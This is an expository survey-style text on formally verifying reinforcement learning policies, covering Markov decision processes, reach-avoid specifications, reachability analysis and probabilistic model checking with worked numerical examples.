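# Formal verification of reinforcement learning policies in stochastic and non-stationary environments

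## Policies, environments and what a proof about them states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, by trial and reward. The agent observes the state of its environment, which is everything it acts on, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics are how it moves from one state to the next, given the action. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for picking an action in each state.

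In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes how reinforcement learning has spread from games to energy management, robotics and epidemic control. He also notes that the guarantees of the older learning theory no longer held once deep neural networks were introduced. Formal verification is an attempt to regain a guarantee by proving a statement about how the policy will behave.

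Testing can bound a policy's failure rate, but it cannot rule out failure. If a policy completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, but a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a year could still have a hundred failures. Longer tests do not remove this risk entirely. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) point out in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that even a model with finitely many states has infinitely many possible runs, some of them arbitrarily long, so success on a sample cannot rule out a run that goes wrong forever. Agents that act in a loop pose a further difficulty because their own actions determine which states they meet next, and small errors compound. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust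 at every step and still end up in an unsafe state.

### States, actions and the induced Markov chain

A proof needs a mathematical model of the environment, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states *S*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of actions *A* and a transition function *P*. For each state *s* and action *a*, *P* gives a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for every possible next state *s*′, and these probabilities sum to 1. Training also needs a reward function, but a safety proof usually doesn't. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the past matters, the modeller has to include the relevant information in the state, such as the remaining charge of a battery that has been running down.

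Take a robot that must cross two slippery squares to reach a goal. In each square it has two actions:

| Action | Advances | Stays put | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The model has four states: first square, second square, goal and fallen. The robot starts on the first square, and the run ends when it reaches the goal or falls. "Slow" halves the risk of falling on each attempt but keeps the robot on the slippery floor for more attempts, so it is not obvious from the table which action is safer. The policy under test always picks "fast".

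*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines policies broadly enough that they can use the whole history of a run and choose among actions at random. The robot's policy simply assigns one action to each state. Fixing that policy removes the "slow" row and leaves no choices in the model. The result is the induced Markov chain, which has only states and transition probabilities. From the first square, the chain moves to the second with probability 0.90, stays with probability 0.08 and ends in a fall with probability 0.02. The same probabilities apply from the second square, with the goal as the next stop.

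Any question about how the trained policy behaves in the model is now a question about this chain. When the model has few states, all that matters about the neural network is the action it picks in each one. A continuum of states is impossible to list, so a proof has to bound the network's output over whole regions of states.

### What a specification demands

A specification is an exact statement of what counts as good behaviour. A safety specification requires that a run never enter a given set of unsafe states, and a reachability specification requires that it eventually reach a given target. Neither is enough alone, because a robot that never moves satisfies the safety specification, and a robot that falls off a ledge onto its target satisfies the reachability specification.

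A reach-avoid specification joins the two demands. In the formulation of Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, a run is good if at some time *t* it is in the target set and at no time up to and including *t* has it been in the unsafe set. The policy meets the specification if, from every permitted starting state,

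Pr(the run reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state) ≥ ρ,

where the threshold ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. For the robot the target is the goal and the unsafe set is the fallen state. The definition is silent on what happens after the target. An aircraft that lands and then rolls off the runway has satisfied it, unless whoever wrote the specification thought to define the target as "landed and stopped".

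Many existing tools check only whether a policy ever picks a forbidden action within a given region of possible inputs, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. In one of their examples, a navigating robot must never choose "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead, whatever the noise in its sensors. These tools are the most mature because such a check needs no model of the environment. A step-wise check could confirm that the policy picks "fast" on both squares in the earlier example, but it could not establish how often the robot falls.

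### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and returns a verdict, typically "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verdict is "holds", and as complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "violated" verdicts are correct.

Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete, usually because they over-approximate. They compute a set that is certain to contain every state or output that can occur, and possibly some that can't. If nothing in this set is unsafe, then no unsafe state or output can occur. If something in it is unsafe, the verifier raises an alarm, which may be false because the unsafe points may be ones that can't occur. For safety, a false alarm is better than a missed danger, but soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful,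 since one that always raises an alarm is also sound.

The term "sound" is used in more than one sense. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are correct, and extends this definition to verifiers of probabilities. A weaker definition is enough for a safety claim. Under it, a probabilistic verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the probability of good behaviour in the model is at least ρ.

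Soundness guarantees that a verdict is correct for the mathematical model the verifier received, but the world may differ from that model even in mundane ways. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) observes that sound methods can correctly bound a network's full-precision output, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds numbers.

### Deterministic, stochastic and non-stationary environments

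*Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies in a straight line at 100 km/h. With no wind, the environment is deterministic, meaning each state and action has exactly one next state, so after an hour the drone has covered 100 km. A proof can follow the reachable set (all the states the system can be in at a given time), and its result is either yes or no.

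Adding wind makes the drone's environment stochastic. In each half-hour the drone covers 45 km in strong wind, 50 km in medium wind or 55 km in weak wind, each with probability 1/3. Its position after an hour is random, but the probabilities do not change over time, and an MDP or a Markov chain describes them fully. The answer to a safety question is now usually a probability.

In a non-stationary environment, the transition probabilities change over time, so the single transition function *P* is replaced by a function *P*ₜ that depends on the time *t*. For example, when stormy weather sets in, strong wind may go from one half-hour in three to one in two. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use the example of a Mars rover that faces varying weather, new terrain and gradual wear to its own parts. They also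 report that safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment. A policy that was safe under the earlier dynamics may be unsafe under the later ones. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the environment changes faster than the agent adapts, violations can occur before the agent catches up.

People often use "non-stationary" for a different problem. A drone that trained in a simulator with light wind and then flies in steady strong wind faces a gap between training and use, but the wind it flies in is not changing at all. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart by asking when the change happens: between training and deployment, during operation, or both. The distinction matters for proofs.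 New measurements can repair a model that was wrong from the start and leave it right, whereas under continuing change the repaired model goes out of date as well. (How fast and how far the change goes matters too.)

### Randomness and ignorance

Badings distinguishes stochastic models from uncertain ones. The chain for the windy drone is stochastic but not uncertain, because every probability in it is exactly 1/3. In practice, someone estimates these probabilities from weather records, and the true values may differ.

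Randomness in the world is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) illustrates both with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force many times, the car will not reach the same speed every time. This variation is aleatoric, and no realistic amount of measurement removes it. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and a better scale reduces it. Without further information, there is no basis for saying that 1,000 kg is more likely than 960 kg.

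Verification has to deal with random events whose probabilities are not known exactly. Badings lets the probability of strong wind range from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of weak wind from 0.15 to 0.4, with medium wind taking the rest. If all three are equally likely, the drone has a 2/3 chance of covering at least 100 km in an hour. Across the allowed probabilities, that chance runs from 0.40 to 0.80, provided the same odds apply in both half-hours. Suilen and colleagues say that requiring exact transition probabilities is often prohibitive in practice. One remedy is the interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability.

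### The threshold and the confidence

Guarantees can involve two probabilities that are easily confused. The threshold ρ is the minimum fraction of the robot's runs that should end well. A guarantee derived from sampled data also has a confidence 1 − δ, meaning there is a probability of at most δ that the samples were misleading enough to make the guarantee false.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) has figures that show the difference. There the parameters of the model, such as the wind conditions, vary from one occasion to the next. Draw *N* sets of parameters and suppose the model meets its specification under every one. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the next draw will meet it with probability at least δ^(1/*N*). The formula is easy to recover for a specification chosen in advance: if the true probability were lower than that, *N* successes in a row would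 have had a probability below δ. For ten draws the bound is 0.794 at confidence 0.9 and 0.631 at confidence 0.99. The data are identical. Whoever wants to be surer has to claim less, or collect more: a hundred draws would give 0.977 and 0.955. (The figure for 3,000 clean test runs comes from the same formula, with δ = 0.05.)

The two numbers can vary separately. Akshay and colleagues derive guarantees that a policy reaches its target with probability 1 (ρ = 1), but because they derive them from samples, the guarantees hold only with confidence 1 − δ. They must also assume a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, which samples cannot provide. A guarantee computed from a model with exactly known probabilities has no δ, however low its ρ. The claim "the system is 99% safe" could refer to either number, so readers need to know which.

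### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee about a policy has six parts: the model, the specification, the starting states, the time horizon, the threshold and the confidence. If any part is missing, the claim has no definite meaning, and changing a part produces a different claim, which may be false. In the drone example, the original claim is that a drone starting from the depot, with each wind equally likely, will have covered at least 100 km after 60 minutes with probability at least 0.6. The true probability is 2/3, so the claim holds.

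| Part changed | New value | Probability | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 2/3 | holds |
| model | strong wind 0.50, medium 0.35, weak 0.15 | 0.40 | fails |
| specification | at least 105 km | 1/3 | fails |
| starting state | 5 km behind the depot | 1/3 | fails |
| time horizon | 90 minutes | 1 | holds |
| threshold | at least 0.9 | 2/3 | fails |

If the wind probabilities are estimated from weather records, the result also holds only with some confidence, so it should be stated as a lower bound on the probability together with the corresponding δ.

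A longer horizon helps the drone because its specification requires only distance, but under a pure safety specification it gives the policy more chances to fail. Žikelić and colleagues raise this problem with methods that certify one action at a time, each safe with probability at least 1 − ε. They point out that the errors accumulate from state to state, so the guarantee may become very weak over a long or unlimited run.

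The policy is also part of the model, because the induced Markov chain depends on it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) therefore argues that engineers must repeat verification after each update of the algorithm, since a single update can change its behaviour a great deal. The paper treats most environmental variables as stationary over long periods, so it considers occasional updates to the environment model sufficient. That assumption may be reasonable for road layouts, but it is much less obviously so for tyre wear or the habits of other drivers.

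In the two-square example, each "fast" step advances the robot with probability 0.90, leaves it in place with probability 0.08 and makes it fall with probability 0.02. The full claim is that, in the chain with these probabilities, a robot starting on the first square eventually reaches the goal without falling with probability at least ρ. The claim has no δ because the example takes the step probabilities as given. If the floor later gets wetter and falls become more frequent, the proof is still correct for the original chain, but it no longer applies to the floor the robot is on.

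## Reachability analysis when the environment is deterministic, and why randomness defeats it

In a deterministic environment, each starting state has exactly one future under a fixed policy, but a proof must still cover infinitely many starting states. Reachability analysis handles them all at once by computing the set of states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on up to a chosen horizon.

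Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write this as a recursion. Let *f* be the combined effect of policy and dynamics over one step, and let *X*₀ be the set of starting states. Then

*R*₀ = *X*₀ and *R*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*R*ₜ),

where *f*(*R*ₜ) contains the successor of every state in *R*ₜ. The policy passes if the last set, *R*_N, lies entirely inside the target and no set along the way overlaps the states to avoid. This is slightly stricter than the reach-avoid specification defined earlier, because every run has to be in the target at the same moment.

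Exact reachable sets are usually too expensive to compute when the policy is a neural network, so tools over-approximate them. A basic version repeats four operations:

1. Enclose the current set in a box, which is one interval for each state variable.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that box.
3. Push the box and the output bounds through the dynamics to get a new box that contains every possible next state.
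4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe set.

If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the policy is safe up to the horizon.

### Two steps by hand

Take a cart on a track, with its position *x* in metres. It should approach a mark at 0, and the track ends at −0.2, so the unsafe set is every position at or below −0.2. In each step the cart moves by the action *u*, so its next position is *x* + *u*. The policy is a network with two ReLU neurons (a ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0):

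*u* = −0.5 · ReLU(*x*) − 0.5 · ReLU(*x* − 1).

The cart starts at a position between 0.8 and 1.2. Over that interval, the first neuron outputs between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the action is between −0.7 and −0.4. Adding the lower bounds of position and action, and then the upper bounds, gives a position between 0.1 and 0.8 after one step.

For the second step, the first neuron outputs between 0.1 and 0.8 and the second outputs 0. The action is between −0.4 and −0.05, so the next position is in [−0.3, 0.75]. This interval overlaps the unsafe set, so the verifier raises an alarm.

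The alarm is false because the calculation paired the position 0.8 with the action −0.7, which the network picks only at 1.2. Under this policy, a cart between 0 and 1 halves its distance to the mark, and a cart beyond 1 moves to 0.5, so the true reachable sets are [0.4, 0.5] and then [0.2, 0.25].

One remedy is to split the starting interval at 1.0, analyse the halves separately and take the union of the results. Another is to track how the action depends on the position, by bounding the network's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Over [0.8, 1.2] the action lies between 0.2 − 0.75*x* and −0.5*x*, so the next position lies between 0.2 + 0.25*x* and 0.5*x*, and therefore within [0.4, 0.6].

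| | After one step | After two steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True set | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.2, 0.25] | |
| One box | [0.1, 0.8] | [−0.3, 0.75] | unknown |
| Two boxes | [0.3, 0.7] | [−0.05, 0.55] | safe |
| One box, straight-line bounds | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.3] | safe |

### Longer horizons and finer boxes

Each step starts from the previous over-approximation, so the analysis also follows states that can't occur, and the error tends to build up. The shape of the box adds to the error. If the true set is tilted or curved, an upright box around it has to include empty corners, and the next step starts from those corners too. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, name this wrapping effect as a reason early tools for neural network policies were so imprecise.

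Everett and colleagues measured the error on a small standard system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons. They divided the area of the computed set by that of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracted 1. Bounding the network separately from the dynamics, as in the one-box calculation above, gave an error of 654,556. Straight-line bounds reduced the error to 1,590, and splitting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced it to 34, in about a quarter of a second. An older and more elaborate optimisation method reached 207 without splitting but took 43 seconds. The bounds from all the methods became looser with every timestep.

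Splitting works well when there are few state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices produces 100 boxes for two variables, but a trillion for the twelve variables of a quadrotor. Practical tools therefore split only where it helps most.

The analysis can also run backwards from a given set to find the states from which the policy leads into it. For a target set, Everett and colleagues compute an under-approximation of these states, so that every state in the approximation is certain to reach the target. If the set is an obstacle, verification requires an over-approximation, so that every state outside it is certain to avoid the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) provides a way to compute this over-approximation.

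### How hard the problem is

Part of the difficulty comes from the network itself. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact verifier may have to search a large share of them. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input from a given set produces an output in another given set, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in their proof, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer.

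Counting the unsafe inputs is at least as hard as finding one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting them is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In a random environment, the probability of a failure depends on how many inputs cause it, so finding one unsafe input is not enough to determine that probability.

Both results concern one pass through the network. When the policy acts in a loop with no time limit, the question becomes undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this by building a network that carries out one instruction of a very simple computer, with its three outputs fed straight back as the next state. The loop reaches a certain state exactly when the computer's program halts. The environment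 only passes on the network's output, so simplifying the dynamics does not make the problem decidable, but fixing a time horizon does.

These are worst cases, and a designer can avoid some of them. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) restricts the network to a special ReLU architecture and the environment to linear dynamics. Computing the exact one-step reachable set then takes only polynomial time in the number of neurons. The paper's practical algorithm ran up to 5,000 times faster than a leading general tool on the same networks.

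### Single decisions and whole trajectories

Marzari and colleagues contrast the step-wise checks described earlier with multi-step verification, which checks whether the policy and environment together can produce a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state. For the cart, a step-wise check can prove that the action never falls below −0.7 when the position is between 0.8 and 1.2. Checking whether the cart stays on the track requires multi-step verification. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table are multi-step.

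The survey's benchmark figures are all for step-wise checks. Some are for enumeration, in which a tool maps the whole region of inputs where the policy picks an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method covered 90.5% in 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02%. On the slowest task, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 79%, while a sampling method covered 90% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%. The sampling methods gain this speed by giving up soundness.

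The survey has no such figures for multi-step verification because no standard benchmarks exist. Marzari and colleagues attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time.

That needs some qualification, since a shared set of whole-trajectory problems does exist for neural network controllers in general. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of a yearly friendly competition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The report describes only two of the benchmarks, spacecraft docking and robot navigation, as using controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others use networks that imitate a conventional controller. The equations of motion are known in all 12 benchmarks, and none of them includes probabilities.

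Results from four of the benchmarks give an idea of what the tools can do:

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s after the car ahead brakes | all four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | one tool needed 33 s; another split the start into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes; a third succeeded only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables |
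| Robot navigation, 6 s | one tool took 412 s for an ordinarily trained controller and 2.3 s for one trained on whole sets of states |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | no tool proved it for the full starting set |

In the docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable while the computed reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on position. The navigation result is more encouraging because it suggests that training can make a policy much easier to verify. Overall, progress is slow. The competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and returning tools verified essentially the same ones as before. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

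### Noise with known limits

Suppose that in each step a gust of wind either pushes the cart 0.05 m towards the end of the track or does not occur. Reachability analysis can handle this by treating the push as an unknown number between −0.05 and 0 and allowing for the worst case. Everett and colleagues do the same with noise in the sensors and in the motion. Their method requires the limits of the noise but not its distribution, and it took 0.11 seconds to compute bounds on 12 steps of a noisy quadrotor's flight.

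A guarantee of this kind remains valid under some changes in the environment. The proof assumes a limit on how strong gusts are but not on how often they occur, so it still holds if gusts become more frequent, but not if they become stronger than that limit.

The drawback is that the verdict does not reflect how likely a failure is. With gusts in every step, a cart that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.35, then to 0.125, and drops below zero in the fourth step. Below zero the network outputs 0, so nothing pushes the cart back, and it passes the end of the track in the eighth step. The verdict "unsafe" is correct, since the cart can fall. But within eight steps it falls only if a gust comes in each of the last five. If gusts come independently with probability 0.1, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they come with probability 0.99, it is about 95%. The reachable set and the verdict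 are the same in both cases.

### Noise without limits

Many models use unbounded noise, such as noise drawn from a normal distribution. If the cart's position varies in each step by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one centimetre, every position on the line is possible after a single step, so every reachable set is the whole line and overlaps the unsafe set. To fall in the first step from 0.8, the cart would need an error of 60 standard deviations. That will never happen in practice, but splitting cannot remove it from the reachable set.

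An engineer could cut the distribution off at four standard deviations and proceed as before. The proof then covers only runs in which no error exceeds the cut-off, and over 1,000 steps there is a 6% chance that at least one does. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and the cart is safe with probability at least 0.94.

Manganaris and colleagues observe that these methods depend on highly accurate, deterministic models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems. They expect the field to give up some of its strong guarantees in order to handle larger systems and models that include randomness. When noise is unbounded, almost any policy has some chance of failing, so a guarantee that it never fails is already impossible and the only open question is how probable failure is.

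### Why the probability must cover the whole trajectory

The obvious replacement for "never" is a probability for each step, such as "safe with probability 0.999 at each step". As noted earlier, such a guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Suppose the phrase means that from every safe state, the next state is safe with probability at least 0.999. Over 1,000 steps the guarantee is then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

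A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. To guarantee a 0.99 probability of safety over those steps, the risk of failure per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

The phrase could also mean something even weaker, that 99.9% of runs are in a safe state at any given moment. A different 0.1% of runs could then be unsafe at each of the 1,000 moments, so that every run fails once. The guaranteed probability that a run stays safe throughout is therefore zero.

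The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound and may be far too pessimistic, because it assigns every step the risk of the worst state, which a good policy may seldom visit. If only ten of the 1,000 steps carry a risk of 0.001 and the rest carry none, the run is safe with probability 0.99. A per-step bound doesn't distinguish these cases because it ignores which states the policy visits and how often. The guarantee must therefore cover whole trajectories, as the reach-avoid specification with its threshold ρ does. For a finite model, the probability of meeting that specification can be computed exactly from the induced Markov chain, while continuous states with noise need a different kind of proof, the supermartingale certificate.

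A claim of this form depends on the probabilities, so it is sensitive to changes that do not affect reachability analysis. If the chance of a gust rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the cart's reachable set does not change, but the risk of a fall from 0.8 within eight steps becomes 32 times as high.

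## Probabilistic model checking of a trained policy

Unlike reachability analysis, probabilistic model checking computes how likely a failure is, for models with finitely many states. The user supplies a model and a property, and the tool returns either a yes or no answer or a probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into building the model, checking the property and extracting further information, such as the best policy. The paper's tool, Storm, is about ten years old. The other widely used checker, PRISM, dates from around 2002.

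To check a trained policy, the tool needs the induced Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one probability of good behaviour.

### Writing the property

Users usually write properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. The modeller first attaches labels to states, such as "goal" and "fallen". A path formula then describes a run:

- X *A*: the next state satisfies *A*.
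- *A* U *B*: the run reaches a state that satisfies *B*, and every state before it satisfies *A* ("until").
- F *B*: the run eventually reaches a state that satisfies *B*.
- F≤*k* *B*: it does so within *k* steps.

The operator P turns a path formula into a claim about a state by adding a threshold. The reach-avoid specification for the robot on the slippery floor becomes

P≥ρ [ ¬fallen U goal ],

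where ¬ means "not".

A PCTL formula is either true or false, but tools also accept P=? in place of the threshold and return the probability. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that the logic does not formally allow this. For an MDP with no fixed policy, the user can ask for the highest or lowest probability that any policy achieves, written Pmax=? and Pmin=?.

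### Solving the two-square example

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probabilities of success from the first and second squares under the policy that always picks "fast". Success has probability 1 at the goal and 0 after a fall. Each remaining probability is the average over the possible next states:

*x*₂ = 0.90 · 1 + 0.08 · *x*₂ + 0.02 · 0

*x*₁ = 0.90 · *x*₂ + 0.08 · *x*₁ + 0.02 · 0

The equation for the second square gives *x*₂ = 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978. Staying put only delays the outcome, so *x*₂ is the probability of a good outcome in a step where the agent does not stay put. The first square has the same probabilities, so *x*₁ = (0.90/0.92)² ≈ 0.957. The policy meets the specification for ρ = 0.95 but not for ρ = 0.96.

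The same calculation for "slow" gives (0.60/0.61)² ≈ 0.967, so the slow action is safer despite the extra time on the floor. A short deadline can reverse the ranking. Within four steps, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.955 if it goes fast and 0.805 if it goes slowly. "Slow" has the higher probability only when the deadline is at least eight steps.

Without a deadline, Pmin=? returns 0.957 and Pmax=? returns 0.967, so the probability under any policy lies between these values. If the threshold is 0.95, there is no need to examine the neural network.

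### Value iteration and when to stop it

A real model has one equation per state, and solving millions of equations directly is slow. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default. This method starts with the value 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the previous values of its successors. In the basic version, the value after *k* rounds is the probability of reaching the goal within *k* steps, so the values rise towards the answer and never exceed it.

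Most tools stop when a round changes the values by less than some small number, often one in a million, but the values can still be far from the answer at that point. Suppose that on a single square the robot advances with probability 0.0000009 per step, falls with probability 0.00000002 and otherwise stays put. Its chance of success is 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000009, which is less than one in a million, so a tool that checks the absolute change stops there and reports a chance of almost zero.

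*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives a less extreme example, where a stopping threshold of 0.05 produces 0.42 when the true value is 0.5. The problem also affects benchmarks and real case studies, though value iteration converges fast enough in most of them. In a safety proof, underestimating the probability of reaching the goal is harmless, but underestimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state may cause the tool to report a dangerous policy as safe.

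Interval iteration solves this by running a second calculation from above, starting at 1. For the two-square robot, the two sets of values for the first square are:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9800 |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0.9604 |
| 3 | 0.9396 | 0.9574 |
| 4 | 0.9552 | 0.9570 |

The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the tool can stop once they are close enough or once they show whether a threshold is met. It can reject a threshold of 0.96 after round 3 and prove one of 0.95 after round 4. If a run can circle forever among some states, the upper bounds may never come down, so the tool has to find and remove such loops first. Hartmanns and Kaminski's method avoids this step. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks the guess with further rounds. If all the values then fall, the guess was a true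 upper bound.

A sound algorithm can still have a faulty proof or a faulty program. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a published sound method whose pseudocode has an omission that causes problems on only one of 78 standard models. The paper presents a version of interval iteration with a machine-checked proof that covers both the mathematics and the compiled code. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors cannot make them false. On 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states, it was about as fast as unverified programs. The parts of the tool that read and prepare the model remain unverified.

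### Building the chain from a neural network

The equations need the policy's action in every reachable state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, obtain these actions by running the network. Their method proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the initial state and run the network on it.
2. Keep every action to which the network gives a probability above zero, and add the states to which those actions can lead.
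3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Combine the actions in each state into one set of transition probabilities and pass the resulting chain to Storm.

Many trained policies randomise, so they may pick different actions when they meet the same state again. To combine the actions, the method weights each one's transition probabilities by how often the policy picks it:

*P*π(*s*′ | *s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

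If the robot picks "fast" with probability 0.7 and "slow" with probability 0.3, it advances with probability 0.7 · 0.90 + 0.3 · 0.60 = 0.81 and falls with probability 0.017. Its chance of success is (0.81/0.827)² ≈ 0.959.

The method queries the network without analyzing its internals, so the hardness results for ReLU networks do not apply, and a larger network only makes each query slower. One of the tested networks had two layers and 1,024 neurons.

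Gross and Spieker compared their method with two baselines. One assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action. The other checks the whole MDP without the policy, which gives a bound over all policies.

| Game and event | Most likely action only | Randomised policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
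| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The Crazy Climber result shows why the model has to include the policy's randomisation. A policy that always took its most likely action would never collide, but the real policy is certain to collide eventually. This is probably because the property has no time limit, so even a rare bad action is bound to occur.

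Building only the reachable part is meant to keep the model small. In the table, however, the randomised policies reached every state of the full MDP, so the method reduced the number of transitions but not the number of states. Nearly all the time went into building the chain, and Storm's calculation took a negligible share.

### Policies on faulty hardware

Sometimes the randomness comes from the hardware that executes the actions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies controllers for systems where the physics is known and deterministic but the execution of actions can go wrong. In the experiments, an action "sticks" with probability 0.2, meaning the hardware executes it twice.

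The MOSAIC algorithm groups the continuous states into boxes and splits each box until the network provably picks the same action throughout each piece. Each piece becomes one choice in a finite MDP, whose outcomes carry the fault probabilities. Because the exact position inside a box is unknown, PRISM computes the probability of failure under the worst choice at every step, which gives an upper bound on the true probability. Where this bound is too high to be useful, the algorithm splits the starting boxes further and repeats the analysis.

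Bacci and Parker tested two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 refinements, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had up to 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the probability of failure was zero. These guarantees cover only seven time steps, while a training episode could last 1,000. The boxes also become harder to manage as the horizon grows, for the same reasons as in the deterministic case.

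### Unlimited time and an unpredictable environment

Some behaviour has no known probability. If another driver may turn left or right and nobody has data on which is more likely, the model can leave the choice open, which is called nondeterminism, and verification then uses the worse of the two. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) combines nondeterminism with random outcomes and sets no time limit. In that paper, a policy is safe if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at or below a threshold for every starting state in a given set and every way of resolving the open choices.

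Their benchmarks have too many states to enumerate, so they group states by whether they satisfy certain conditions, such as *x* + *y* ≤ 1. A solver checks whether any state in a group leads to another group under an action that the network picks in that state. If so, the abstract model includes that transition. The abstract model over-approximates the real behaviour, so if it is safe, the policy is too.

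If the abstract model is unsafe, the danger may come only from grouping states together. The algorithm collects abstract paths to unsafe states until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether the real policy can follow them. A path may be impossible because the environment doesn't allow it or because the network picks a different action. Each path may also be possible, but only from a different starting state. Two paths of probability 0.1 from different starting states do not add up to a risk of 0.2 from either one. When a check fails, the algorithm adds conditions that separate the wrongly grouped states and starts again. It always finishes because the number of states is finite.

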